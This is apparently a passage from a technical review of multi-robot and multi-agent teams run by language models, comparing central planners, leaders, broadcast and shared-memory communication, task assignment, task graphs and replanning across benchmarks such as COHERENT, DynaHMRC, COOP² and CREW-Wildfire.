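The comparison may not have tested COHERENT as it was originally designed. Yu and colleagues describe a version in which the central model issues commands to all the robots at every step and the robots only carry them out. In the original, each robot has its own model that picks an action and reports back. If the description is accurate, DynaHMRC beat something closer to the plain central planner, which also did poorly in the original tests. DynaHMRC also used about 1.8 times as many tokens per task, so some of its lead may come from more computation.

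Another of their experiments gives better evidence that a central prompt can become overloaded. In the packing task, they lengthened the prompt history from 10 steps to 15. When nothing changed during the task, COHERENT's success rate fell from 31% to 6%, while DynaHMRC's rose from 65% to 89%. A central prompt holds every robot's history, so it fills up several times faster than a prompt for one robot. When the goal changed partway through, the longer history hurt both designs, probably because it contained more about the old goal.

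A single mistake in a central plan can stop a whole team, as happened in one failed run where three robots had to put a book, a fork and a bar of soap into a tray. By step 9, the central model had counted a tube of toothpaste as one of the three objects. Once the soap was in the tray, the model treated the task as finished or nearly finished, and for several steps it told the robots to wait. At step 27 it instructed the fixed arm to pick up the fork, which wasn't there, and time ran out three steps later. Peers can make the same kind of mistake, for instance when one agent wrongly announces that the task is complete and the others accept this, but they can at least check the claim against their own observations.

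### A leader or a broadcast in the household tests

Liu and colleagues compared two ways of coordinating agents in their household simulator. In a broadcast, every agent sends one message to all the others before acting. With a leader, the other agents report to one agent, which gives every agent, including itself, one instruction for the next step. Each agent's model then turns its instruction into an action. For n agents, both methods take n calls for messages and n for actions, but the leader reads all the reports and assigns all the work in a single call.

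With two agents, having a leader worked best for most models, but by small margins. It raised Gemma 4 31B's success rate from 83% to 86% on parallel tasks and from 82% to 85% on sequential tasks, a gain of three tasks out of 96 in each case. Qwen3-VL-32B also gained three sequential tasks, and GPT-5.4 gained none. The leader had a clearer effect on how often agents mistakenly tried to enter each other's zones. For Qwen3-VL-32B, that rate fell from 17% to 5%.

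Liu and colleagues also tried a discussion that could continue for several rounds until the agents agreed. It reduced conflicts over objects, but Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-VL-32B completed slightly fewer sequential tasks with it than with a single broadcast. A second round of dialogue also made results worse in COHERENT's tests.

Teams with a leader stopped benefiting from extra agents at a smaller size than broadcast teams did. On parallel tasks, Qwen3-VL-32B did best with three agents under a leader and four under broadcast, while the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B did best with two and three, respectively. The exact peaks are uncertain, since the larger model's broadcast teams completed only one more task with four agents than with three. But teams with a leader would be expected to peak earlier if a single model has to read every report and find useful work for every agent.

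A stronger leader can't fully make up for weak workers, who still have to recognise objects and pick them up. When a stronger model led a weaker one, the team completed nearly as many parts of its tasks as a team made up entirely of the stronger model, but its success rate on whole tasks was only slightly above the midpoint between an all-weak and an all-strong team.

### Why the results differ

| Test | What the central model or leader knew | Robots or agents | Best design |
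|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes and warehouse, 2023 | nearly everything | 4–32 | central plan with robot checks |
| COHERENT | all robots' observations | up to three types | central plan with robot feedback |
| DynaHMRC | for the central planner, all observations and history | 2–4 | robots' own models with an elected leader |
| MECoBench | its own view and the others' reports | 2–5 | leader in small teams, broadcast in larger ones |

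In the first three tests, the best design had both a plan for the whole team and a model for each robot. Plain dialogue did badly in 2023 and again in COHERENT's tests, and a central model did worse without feedback than with it. The DynaHMRC paper presents its system as decentralized, but the system lost 13 points without its leader. The evidence against plain dialogue and against central planning without feedback is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular way of combining dialogue with central planning.

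The information available to each model explains part of the remaining difference. If a central model has all the information, the robots' models can contribute only by catching its mistakes. If the robots search separate rooms, their models also have information that the central planner lacks, and the planner depends on how well that information reaches it. More information doesn't always help the leader. In the household tests, adding the workers' camera images to their reports helped Gemma 4 31B as a leader but lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's success rate.

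Long prompts can cause problems for both peer dialogue and central planning. In 2023, the peer dialogues ran out of room in the prompt because every speaker added to a shared conversation. In DynaHMRC, the central planner had to read too much, while each robot's model kept its own short history. A peer design with short, selective messages avoids the first problem, and a central planner with a compact record of the state may avoid the second.

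The model's strength can matter more than the design. In the 2023 tests, an unchecked central planner using GPT-4 solved 75% of the simpler box-moving runs, while the checked design using GPT-3.5 solved 27.5%. GPT-5.4 did about as well with a broadcast as with a leader. The strongest models of late 2026 may need even less structure, but none of these four studies tested them.

A central planner is a sensible starting point for a small team whose whole situation fits comfortably into one prompt. It needs one model call per round, and ordinary code can catch collisions and impossible actions. Giving each robot its own model becomes worthwhile when the robots regularly get information that the central model lacks, though the team should still keep a shared plan.

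### Matching jobs to unlike bodies

Whoever makes the plan has to give each job to a robot that can do it. Write c(r, j) for the cost of having robot r do job j, such as the distance it must travel, and let x(r, j) be 1 if r gets the job and 0 if not. The standard assignment problem is to

minimise Σ c(r, j) · x(r, j)

so that every job gets exactly one robot, no robot gets more than one job, and x(r, j) = 0 wherever robot r lacks an ability that job j requires.

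Suppose a table and a high shelf both need searching. The drone is 2 metres from the table and 5 from the shelf. A wheeled robot is 4 metres from the table and can't see the shelf. If each job went to the nearest robot, the drone would get the table and no robot would be left that could search the shelf. The best assignment sends the wheeled robot to the table and the drone to the shelf, for a total travel distance of 9 metres. A robot with a rare ability should generally stay free for the jobs that need it.

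A language model is useful here mainly for working out which abilities a job requires. The instruction "Get something to eat", for example, doesn't include the facts that the kitchen door is closed and that only the robot dog can open it. Once the requirements are known, ordinary code can rule out unsuitable robots and find the most efficient assignment. COHERENT partly does this. A program lists the actions each robot can take, but a central model still chooses the robot, and the system detects a bad choice only when that robot's own model reports it.

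DynaHMRC relies on the robots' descriptions of themselves, which don't always prevent mistakes. In some runs, the drone asked the fixed arm to open a refrigerator on the other side of the room. Yu and colleagues also saw robots stick too closely to their roles. A wheeled robot assigned to carry objects waited for another robot to find them, although it could have helped search. A plan should therefore record what else a robot can do while its main job is on hold.

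Some limits on what robots may do aren't in any description. In DynaHMRC's tests, only the fixed arm was allowed to put an object in its final place, and the other robots found this out only when an attempt failed. A rule like this has to go into the plan after the first failure, or each robot will discover it separately.

### Keeping track of what depends on what

A plan also needs an order. A task graph records it by drawing an arrow from one job to another wherever the first must be finished before the second can start. A job is ready when all the jobs with arrows pointing to it are done. Take a simple sandwich that a fixed arm has to stack, with made-up times:

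| Job | Steps | Must come after |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the bread | 4 | – |
| Stack the bread | 1 | fetching the bread |
| Open the fridge | 3 | – |
| Fetch the ham | 5 | opening the fridge |
| Stack the ham | 1 | stacking the bread, fetching the ham |

At the start, two jobs are ready: fetching the bread and opening the fridge. With one robot to carry things and the arm to stack them, the sandwich takes 13 steps. A second carrier reduces this to 9. A third carrier changes nothing, because opening the fridge, fetching the ham and stacking it take 9 steps in a row however many robots are available. In general, if W is the total work and L is the length of the longest chain, a team of n robots needs at least

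max(W / n, L)

steps. The graph can therefore show, before anybody runs a test, when another agent would have nothing useful to do.

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built VillagerAgent, a planner for teams in the game Minecraft, around this kind of graph. COHERENT instead keeps a running list of proposals and feedback. The list suits a chain of handovers but doesn't show which jobs could run at the same time.

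A graph also helps only if its record of finished jobs is right. If a program marks the fork as done only when the simulator or a camera confirms that it is in the tray, it won't count the job as finished when a robot puts a tube of toothpaste there instead. If somebody later removes the fork, the program has to reopen that job and any jobs that depend on it. A language model can still make mistakes in drawing the graph. If it leaves out an arrow, a robot can be sent to fetch ham from a closed fridge. If it adds an unnecessary arrow, a robot can end up waiting for no reason.

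### Training models to work in a team

All the planners above used general-purpose models, except for one version of DynaHMRC. For this version, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a robot's own computer. They prepared it in four steps:

1. People and GPT-4o wrote sequences of actions for the team's tasks.
2. The simulator carried them out, and the researchers kept only the runs that completed the task. People also cleaned up wasteful sequences from GPT-4o.
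3. The researchers split each run into single decisions. Each example contained what the robot's model would have seen and the action it should choose, and GPT-4o added the reasoning that led to the action.
4. They trained the model to reproduce both the reasoning and the action on 30,390 such examples.

The model needed training on both the reasoning and the actions. On packing tasks of medium difficulty, the model trained on both succeeded 83%, 71% and 100% of the time with two, three and four robots. Trained on the actions alone, it succeeded 0%, 4% and 11% of the time, because it could imitate a plausible next move but did not keep track of the goal or what the other robots were doing. Trained on the reasoning alone, it succeeded 0% of the time because it never learned to produce usable commands.

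The table compares the trained model with GPT-4o in the same team design.

| Condition | Trained Qwen3-4B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 85% | 82% |
| The goal changes | 80% | 83% |
| Some areas close | 98% | 85% |
| A robot joins | 87% | 77% |
| A robot leaves | 79% | 60% |

The small model also sent far fewer messages. It did slightly worse only when the goal changed. Yu and colleagues think its efficiency was the cause, because a robot that has stacked three layers of a sandwich when the order changes has more to undo than a robot that has stacked only one.

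Size alone did not make up for a lack of this training. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model of the same family, reached only 37% in the same design when nothing changed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 76%. But the small model, unlike the others, had practised the same kinds of tasks in the same simulator. When it had to pack objects that weren't in its training examples, its success rate fell modestly, from 80% to 74%, though a new object is a much smaller change than a new building or a new kind of job. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the table doesn't show how the small model would compare with a current one.

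A model that copies successful runs mainly learns the kinds of solutions in those runs, while reinforcement learning can also reward solutions that nobody demonstrated. *VIKI-R* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models that process both images and text how to coordinate teams of different kinds of robots. Liu and colleagues point out that tests like *VIKI-R*'s mostly have the model answer questions or reason about a scene without acting in it. A good score is evidence that a model can pick suitable robots and put their jobs in order, but the model never has to respond when a robot fails at a job, for example by dropping an object.

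## Deciding what agents tell each other, and when

Whoever makes the plan needs information that only some of the agents have. If a firefighter agent finds that flames have cut off its route, its teammates can learn this only from a message or by going to look. But a model takes time to write each message, and every agent that reads it has more text to work through. Published results seem to conflict on whether messages help. One team of three scored about three times as high on joint tasks when it could talk, and another scored about three times as high overall when it couldn't.

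### Five channels and what they cost

Suppose three agents are laying a table. A has just seen the last clean glass in the bedroom, B is about to search the kitchen for it, and C is carrying plates. A designer could let them share this information in several ways:

- **Broadcast.** A announces to everyone where the glass is. B can change its plan before acting, but C also has to read a message it has no use for.
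- **Turn-taking.** The agents speak in a fixed order, and each reads what the earlier speakers wrote. If B speaks before A, it commits to searching the kitchen and may have to revise its plan afterwards.
- **Reports to a leader.** A reports the glass to C, the leader. C then instructs A to pick it up and B to fetch the forks.
- **Images to a leader.** Each worker adds its current camera views to its report, so C may notice a glass that A overlooked.
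- **Shared memory.** Nobody sends a message. A writes the glass's location into a record that all three read before acting, and adds a claim that it will fetch the glass itself.

The table shows the number of readings in one round, where a reading is one agent reading one message. The counts for turn-taking assume that each agent reads only messages from earlier speakers.

| Channel | 2 agents | 3 agents | 6 agents | Extra model calls in a row before the team acts |
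|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 2 | 6 | 30 | 1 |
| Turn-taking | 1 | 3 | 15 | one per agent |
| Reports to a leader, instructions back | 2 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Shared memory | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

Turn-taking needs half as many readings as broadcast but takes longest, because only one agent can write at a time. With shared memory, each reading covers the whole record, which gets longer as more agents write in it. With a leader, sending images doesn't change the number of readings, but if each agent has four camera views, the leader of a team of six would have to interpret 24 views instead of its own 4.

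Agents may also read the same message more than once. In one team design that Hyun and colleagues tested in their forest-fire simulator, agents have two rounds of messages per step, and each message stays in their prompts for three steps. If every agent broadcast in every round, each prompt would contain 30 messages from teammates in a team of six and 84 in a team of 15.

Across the four designs, the number of model calls and the amount of text the models wrote grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. In the design where every agent's model checks a central plan, the amount of text the models read grew with the square of the number of agents, because each check includes the state of the whole team. If both trends held exactly, going from 3 agents to 15 would multiply the text written by 5 and the text read by 25.

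### What a household team loses without messages

Liu and colleagues removed messages from their two-agent household teams and also compared three ways of talking. Discussions could run for several rounds. The table shows the results for Gemma 4 31B.

| Channel | Success, parallel tasks | Success, sequential tasks | Failed handovers | Tokens per step, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 18% | 49% | 4,540 |
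| Broadcast | 83% | 82% | 32% | 8,042 |
| Discussion | 80% | 81% | 22% | 8,978 |
| Leader | 86% | 85% | 14% | 8,724 |

On sequential tasks, where each agent must stay in its own zone, broadcasting raised the number of tokens per step by 77% but more than quadrupled the success rate. To pass an object across the boundary, the two agents have to stand within two metres of each other, and without messages they have no good way to agree on where to meet. The success rates of two Qwen models also fell without messages, from 37% to 7% and from 62% to 6%. On parallel tasks, where either agent could do the whole job alone, Gemma's success rate fell by only 11 percentage points without messages.

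Whether the agents finished depended much more on being able to talk than on which channel they used. The channel also affected how smoothly they worked, though the effect varied by model. With a leader, Gemma's rate of failed handovers fell by more than half, while Qwen3-VL-32B's rose from 29% to 38%.

Messages also mattered more in larger teams. For Qwen3-VL-32B on parallel tasks, the gap between talking and silent teams grew from 22 percentage points with two agents to 38 with four.

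### Why silence lost in one test and won in another

Tessera and colleagues removed messages from teams of three playing the survival game ALEM on the hard setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, and Gemma 4 31B's from 8.8% to 3.8%. Scores for ordinary tasks changed much less, from 13.8% to 11.6% for Gemini and from 7.3% to 8.3% for Gemma. The agents seem to have needed messages mainly for joint tasks.

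The teams' messages fit this explanation. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled a sample of them without being told which model had written each one. Gemini's teams discussed timing in 36% of their messages and Gemma's in 22%. Gemini's teams also more often assigned actions to teammates (41% against 31%) and proposed a target for several agents (39% against 31%).

Yang and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result in COOP². Three GPT-5.4 agents collecting resources did best when they couldn't communicate. The table shows averages over five runs and the standard deviation of the score.

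| | Silent | Leader | Turn-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 809 ± 406 | 267 ± 174 | 182 ± 85 |
| Steps completed | 100 | 68 | 54 |
| Score per step | 8.2 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Messages | 0 | 37 | 27 |
| Interruptions | 0 | 19 | 22 |
| Place violations | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Prerequisite violations | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The silent team's lead is probably real, but with five runs and such a large spread, its size is very uncertain.

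COOP² runs against the clock, so a team that spends time talking gets fewer steps. Talking doesn't use up steps in ALEM, because an agent sends its message in the same reply as its action and the game has no such clock.

At the silent team's rate of about 8 points per step, the talking teams would have scored about 550 with a leader and 440 with turn-taking. They scored 267 and 182. By this rough estimate, the lost steps account for about half of the gap between each talking team and the silent team. The true share could be larger, because the most valuable resources require tools that take a long time to make, so the last steps of an episode are probably worth more than the first.

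The two scores also reward different things. COOP² gives points for every unit collected, so an agent with a wood pickaxe can keep earning 10 points per stone without meeting a teammate. ALEM rewards each achievement once per episode and scores joint tasks separately, so extra solo work can't raise the coordination score. A busy team that rarely cooperates can therefore do well in COOP² and badly on coordination in ALEM. The silent team's 809 points don't show how much its agents earned alone and how much they earned together.

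The results of the two tests differ less on the requirements for joint work. The COOP² teams that talked came slightly closer to getting enough agents into place and tried less often to collect something without the right tool. Messages seem to have helped them prepare their attempts somewhat better, but not enough to make up for the lost time.

That still may not explain why the talking teams earned only half as much per step. The rules for talking could be part of the reason. In COOP², a message interrupts an agent carrying out a plan, and followers have to wait for their leader and speakers for their turn. Yang and colleagues also noticed that agents taking turns tended to follow the earlier speakers, so they were slower to move on to new resources. ALEM's agents don't have to wait for a turn and can choose to send nothing, an option COOP² didn't test. ALEM didn't test a leader or a fixed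 speaking order.

The time spent talking and the difference in scoring probably explain much of the conflict between the two tests, but nobody has checked this directly. One could rerun COOP² with the clock stopped while agents talk, and count solo and joint resources separately. If the silent team still collected more joint resources, the results of the two tests would really conflict.

There is little sign that silence is better in general. In COOP²'s block-pushing world, three GPT-5.4 agents scored 1 point under all three arrangements, although the silent team had 78 steps and the turn-taking team only 37. (In the resource world, a leader even raised the scores of the two weaker models in teams of six.)

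### Talking only when there is a reason

If talking takes time, agents could save some of it by talking only when they need to. CoELA encourages this by making agents use a turn to send each message, but this may also discourage useful reports. On the smaller scouting level in CREW-Wildfire, three drones have to find a fire, and the team scores a point for each drone over it, up to two. CoELA's teams scored 0 in every run, while teams using CAMON, where the current leader receives all the agents' observations, averaged 1.6. The designs differ in other ways too, so using a turn for each message may not be the cause. Hyun and colleagues suggest that regular rounds of messages are better suited to sharing observations.

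A program can also check the agents' plans for problems. In an extension of COOP², the program groups agents by the resource they are going for and estimates whether each group will meet the requirements. Suppose three agents are heading for iron and one of them has no stone pickaxe. The program opens a temporary channel for them and tells them which requirement they are about to miss. They revise their plans and can bring in a teammate from outside the group. The program then won't open another channel about the same iron for a while.

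Yang and colleagues report that this improves task success but adds messages and decision time. In the run they show in detail, a team using GPT-5.4-mini kept collecting wood until the first of these conversations, then began making tools and eventually reached coal. The method needs a program that contains the task's requirements and can predict when a plan will fail to meet them, which is much easier to build for a grid world than for a real kitchen.

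With a gate, the language model decides whether to send a message and to whom. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes one in a grid game where four to eight agents gather resources and see only their immediate surroundings. The model first decides whether an agent needs to communicate, then picks one teammate to receive the message. Compared with broadcasting to everyone in a team of eight, good choices avoid seven readings when an agent has nothing useful to report and six when only one teammate needs the news.

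### Which messages go with success

Liu and colleagues used keyword rules to search their broadcast teams' messages for different kinds of content, then compared success rates between cases with and without each kind. The table gives the difference in percentage points, pooled over all their models.

| Kind of message | Share of cases, parallel | Difference, parallel | Share of cases, sequential | Difference, sequential |
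|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own plan | 76% | +4.6 | 86% | +16.9 |
| Concrete request | 57% | +12.2 | 54% | +13.1 |
| Own location | 47% | +9.1 | 68% | +7.6 |
| Object found | 26% | +5.0 | 16% | −6.7 |
| Question about a teammate | 18% | −10.1 | 49% | −15.5 |
| Correction of a mistake | 17% | −6.7 | 7% | −11.3 |
| Broad job assignment | 16% | +1.9 | 9% | −11.5 |

A concrete request, such as asking a teammate to get the second apple from the kitchen and bring it to the coffee table, corresponds closely to actions on the teammate's list. A broad assignment, such as "I'll handle the kitchen and the bathroom," leaves open what to do next and when the job is finished. This could explain why concrete requests are associated with much higher success, and broad assignments with little or no improvement.

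These are only correlations, though, and some are misleading. Agents ask where a teammate is when something has already gone wrong, so forbidding the question would probably not help. On sequential tasks, reports of being stuck were more than twice as common in cases with such questions (3.9% against 1.6%).

Corrections are an even clearer example. On parallel tasks, teams that corrected mistakes had picked up a wrong object about three times per case, compared with 1.4 times for the other teams. Corrections were associated with lower success until Liu and colleagues compared cases with similar numbers of wrong objects. In that comparison, corrections were associated with higher success, by 2.4 percentage points on parallel tasks and 11.8 on sequential ones.

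They made no such adjustment for concrete requests. Stronger models may write more of these requests and also succeed more often for other reasons. A fairer test would use one model on the same tasks and change only the instructions about what to write. Telling agents to name specific objects, places and actions in their requests is easy enough to try before anyone has run that test.

### Fixed formats, shared memory and images

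Designers can also restrict the form of messages. Chu and colleagues gave pairs of agents different parts of the evidence needed to answer a question. When the agents could send only a few types of message, such as a request for information or a piece of evidence, instead of conversing freely, all five models tested wrote 45% to 73% fewer message tokens. Their scores also rose by 1 to 7 points out of 100.

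In a harder task, five agents had to find a meeting time without revealing their whole calendars. With free chat, they succeeded in 1% to 23% of cases, depending on the model. Adding a structured memory of proposed and rejected times raised this to between 2% and 40%. Success reached 42% to 64% when the agents also had to do a rough search, propose times and vote, in that order. Three of the four models wrote at least about twice as much under this procedure as in free chat, so structure doesn't always shorten the conversation. The agents had no bodies and their calendars didn't change, so the results are weak evidence about robots that have to act while others are still talking.

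Shared memory removes conversation altogether. In the version by Liu and colleagues, every agent reads and rewrites the same record. It lists each agent's location, plan and held objects, and the claims that reserve an object for one agent. A claim on a glass, for example, gives the glass's source and destination, and a state that changes from "planned" to "holding", "delivering" and "done".

With models of the Qwen3-VL family, shared memory used far fewer tokens than broadcast and raised the success rate on parallel tasks. Teams also made faster progress early on, but their success rate fell on sequential tasks. A shared record can show that an agent is carrying a glass to the door, but the agents still have to agree on when to meet to hand it over. Two agents that read the record at the same moment may also both see that the glass is free and try to claim it, so the program has to process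 claims one at a time and refuse the second.

Workers' images can show a leader things the workers failed to notice or describe. Receiving images helped Gemma 4 31B as a leader but not Qwen3-VL-32B, perhaps because Gemma is better at reading them, though both made slightly more progress over the course of the task. With results from only two models and two-agent teams, it is hard to say how well a leader must read images to benefit from them, but one that often confuses objects in its own images will probably confuse them in its workers' images too.

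### How one false report spreads

In one household run, an agent falsely announced that everything was on the bathroom counter and the task was complete, and the whole team waited until the steps ran out. Such false claims appeared in 1% of parallel cases and 1.5% of sequential cases. None of those teams succeeded, so their success rate was 74 percentage points below that of other teams in parallel cases and 41 points below in sequential cases. Because the mistake is so rare, it lowers the average success rate by less than one point, which is easy to miss.

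A mistaken object can spread in the same way:

1. One agent announces that it has found the wineglass and will pick it up.
2. It picks up a bowl instead and puts it on the kitchen table.
3. Two teammates have read the announcement, so they turn to the plate and the water glass.
4. Nobody looks for the wineglass again, and the task ends without it.

Without the announcement, the teammates would probably have kept looking. The message turned one agent's mistake into a belief shared by the team.

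Larger teams have more agents that could start such an error. If each agent had a 0.5% chance of wrongly announcing that the task was finished, at least one would do so in about 1% of cases with two agents and 3% with six. Larger teams also have more agents that could catch the mistake, but only if they check. Liu and colleagues' prompts included a field for the task's current progress, and the false claims still spread, so putting the right information beside a false message may not be enough.

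Checking the simulator's state or a new camera view is a more reliable way to decide whether a job is done than trusting agents' messages. An agent can report that it put an object on the table at step 12, but the team should mark the job as done only after a check confirms it. The team shouldn't stop until it has checked every item this way. Reports of what an agent saw, with the time and place, are also easier to check than conclusions such as "the kitchen is finished".

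### Choosing a channel

The evidence is too thin to recommend one channel for every team, but it supports a sensible order in which to try things:

1. Run the team without messages first, and record solo and joint tasks separately. If the jobs are independent and the agents rarely get in each other's way, it may not need a channel.
2. Put facts that remain useful for many steps into shared memory, such as which rooms somebody has searched and who has claimed which object. Have ordinary code fill in positions and finished jobs where it can.
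3. For handovers and simultaneous tasks, add short messages that name the object, the place, the agents involved and the step at which they should act. In a system like ALEM, a message goes out together with an action, so its readers can respond at the next step at the earliest. The agreed step has to be late enough for them to get there.
4. Send a message only to the agents that need it, unless it could change everybody's plan.
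5. Try a leader if agents keep choosing conflicting jobs. Add images only if the leader's model reads them well.
6. Save longer discussions for conflicts that a single round didn't settle, and set a limit on the number of rounds.
7. Compare the result with the silent team under the same limits on steps, time and tokens. If the real job has a deadline, keep the clock running while the agents talk.

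The log usually shows whether a team is talking too little or too much. In CREW-Wildfire, Hyun and colleagues found that some agents cut the same tree because they lacked a shared understanding of the work, while others sent vague instructions back and forth, each trying to take charge of the whole plan.

| What the log shows | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Agents search a room that a teammate has already searched | too little talk | a shared list of searched rooms |
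| Agents reach a joint task but act at different steps | too little about timing | an agreed step in the message |
| Agents often ask where a teammate is | too little routine information | positions added by code |
| Messages repeat earlier ones without new facts | too much talk | messages only when something has changed |
| Agents keep abandoning plans after reading messages | too many interruptions | delivery of non-urgent messages after the current action |
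| The team completes fewer steps and no more joint tasks than a silent one | too much talk | fewer rounds or fewer recipients |

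## Replanning when conditions change

A team of agents can agree on a good plan and still fail because the world has changed since the model began writing it. For example, a robot arm might drop a box, someone might move a mug, or wind might carry a fire across a road.

Suppose each agent's plan relies on something that changes at random about once a minute. If the model thinks for 15 seconds and the agent then takes 30 seconds to act, the plan stays valid throughout with probability e^(−45/60), or 0.47. If three agents depend on one another's plans and the changes are independent, all three plans stay valid only about 10% of the time. Cutting the thinking time to one second raises that to only about 20%, because most of the risk comes from the time spent acting. Faster models help, but agents also have to notice when a plan is no longer valid and replace it.

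### Two clocks

COOP² keeps track of this with two clocks. One counts the world's steps, each of which is one joint action. The other measures real time, which agents use up by reasoning, talking and waiting. An episode ends when either clock reaches its limit, so its length in steps is

T* = min{T, κ(T̂)}

where T is the limit on steps and κ(T̂) is the number of steps that fit into the real-time limit T̂.

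The world advances only when every agent has a plan to carry out. In the timeline below, A is chopping wood while B and C head for coal, which takes two agents to collect. The times are invented, and each world step takes one second.

| Real time | World steps | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | – | reasons | reasons | reasons |
| 2–4 s | – | waits | waits | reasons |
| 4–7 s | 1–3 | executes | executes | executes |
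| 7–9 s | – | waits | waits | finds the coal gone and reasons |
| 9–10 s | – | waits | reads a warning from C | settles on a new plan |
| 10–14 s | – | waits | makes a new plan | waits |
| from 14 s | 4 onwards | executes | executes | executes |

In 14 seconds the world advances three steps. A waits for nine of those seconds, although its own plan hasn't changed. Without the warning, the world would have moved again at 10 seconds, so the interruption loses four steps. All three agents lose them, for a total of 12 agent-steps, while a wasted walk to the missing coal uses only B's steps. If every agent's time is equally valuable, the warning is worthwhile only if it saves B more than 12 steps, or more than 24 in a team of six.

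Yang and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4 in the resource world are consistent with this. "Steps per plan" is the number of completed steps divided by the average number of plans each agent made.

| | Silent | Leader | Turn-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed, 3 agents | 100 | 68 | 54 |
| Steps completed, 6 agents | 68 | 46 | 21 |
| Steps per plan, 3 agents | 5.6 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Steps per plan, 6 agents | 5.8 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

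Larger teams complete fewer steps even when their agents don't talk, probably because the environment has to wait for the slowest of six agents instead of three. In teams that do talk, plans also don't last as long.

In COOP², the world pauses while the team plans. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026) is closer to a real building because events continue while the model plans. One model directs several robots, and any skills it has already started keep running while it decides what to do next. At each decision, the model receives a batch of new events, such as a user's request or a report that a robot has finished. It can then start new skills, answer the user, or wait for the next event. Another robot may fail while the model is still handling a report.

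### What happened in CREW-Wildfire

The broadest test of teams in a changing world is still Hyun and colleagues' forest-fire simulator, in which they ran four designs on GPT-4o: CoELA, HMAS-2, CAMON and Embodied. HMAS-2, by Chen and colleagues, combines central planning with checks. In CAMON, the leader reviews each teammate's next action, and the teammate it has just advised becomes the new leader. CoELA and Embodied have no leader, and Embodied's agents exchange messages before each chooses an action.

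The first table gives average scores on the levels that reward progress. A team that does nothing scores 0 on all of them.

| Level | Agents | Maximum | CAMON | CoELA | Embodied | HMAS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut marked trees, small | 3 | 18 | 18.0 | 14.0 | 14.6 | 17.4 |
| Cut marked trees, large | 10 | 75 | 72.0 | 57.7 | 50.3 | 56.3 |
| Cut marked lines, small | 3 | 30 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
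| Cut marked lines, large | 7 | 105 | 94.3 | 83.7 | 90.3 | 90.3 |
| Scout a fire, small | 3 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Scout a fire, large | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transport firefighters, small | 7 | 6 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Transport firefighters, large | 14 | 12 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Rescue 3 civilians, known location | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Rescue 9 civilians, known location | 3 | 9 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
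| Search and rescue | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Search, rescue and transport | 14 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Teams did well when the task involved stationary trees at listed locations, but no team rescued any civilians when the teams had to find them first.

On the fire levels, a team loses one point for each tree destroyed and 20 for each agent lost. In the full scenario, it also loses 100 for each civilian lost.

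| Level | Agents | CAMON | CoELA | Embodied | HMAS-2 | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinguish a known fire | 8 | −593 | −635 | −636 | −624 | −520 |
| Contain a known fire | 6 | −737 | −751 | −757 | −739 | −661 |
| Find and suppress a fire | 8 | −1,063 | −1,063 | −1,063 | −1,063 | −1,063 |
| The same, with transport | 14 | −730 | −730 | −730 | −730 | −730 |
| Full scenario | 15 | −5,572 | −5,516 | −5,539 | −5,523 | −5,503 |

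When the location of the fire was known, every design scored lower than a team that never moved. The gap on the extinguishing level was 74 to 117 points, about the penalty for losing four to six of the eight firefighters. Losing four or five of the six agents would explain the gap on the containment level. The teams may therefore have lost agents while the forest burned about as much as it would have anyway. Each level had only three random starts, and even the idle team's score varied by nearly 200 points between maps, so the size of the gap is not reliable. The direction is fairly believable because all four designs scored lower on both levels.

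When teams had to find the fire first, all their scores were identical to the idle team's. These teams seem never to have affected the fire, so their results don't measure how well they would have adapted to it.

Hyun and colleagues also convert the scores into a rating from 0 to 1 for each skill, but these ratings overstate the teams' abilities. Under their formula, an idle team would be rated about 0.11 for plan adaptation because it gets credit for losing no agents. CoELA was rated 0.09. CAMON had the highest rating, 0.24, but about two-thirds of that came from rescuing civilians whose location it already had. For sharing observations, an idle team would be rated 0.07, the same as CoELA.

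Based on the logs, duplicated work appears to be one of two main causes, and it happened even in designs with a leader. When CAMON's team had to build a firebreak, a cleared strip meant to stop the fire, the leader sent several agents to the same tree instead of dividing up the strip.

The other cause is that agents keep following outdated plans. When the fire crossed a boundary the team had set up, most agents carried on as before, and many burned. The designs can explain some of this. In CoELA, an agent can't make a new decision until its current action ends, so a firefighter on a long walk can't turn back however close the fire comes. CAMON has the same rule, although its leader can override an action. But Embodied and HMAS-2 prompt for new actions at every step, and they did no better, so GPT-4o evidently kept to old plans even when it could change them. Slow thinking is an unlikely explanation,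 because in the published procedures the simulator advances only after all the agents have chosen their actions.

Newer models might do much better in the same designs, but nobody seems to have published a rerun with them. *AI4Fire* (October 2026), a review and test of language models on fire tasks, still lists CREW-Wildfire with four configurations from one model family.

### Deciding when to replan

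One policy is to replan after every step. *AEROS* (2026) tested this on a single robot whose alignment failed 30% of the time. A fixed plan succeeded in 70 of 100 trials, and replanning after each step succeeded in all 100. The test made the fixed plan's failures almost inevitable, since alignment was expected to succeed in only 70% of trials. Replanning also took five planner calls per trial instead of one.

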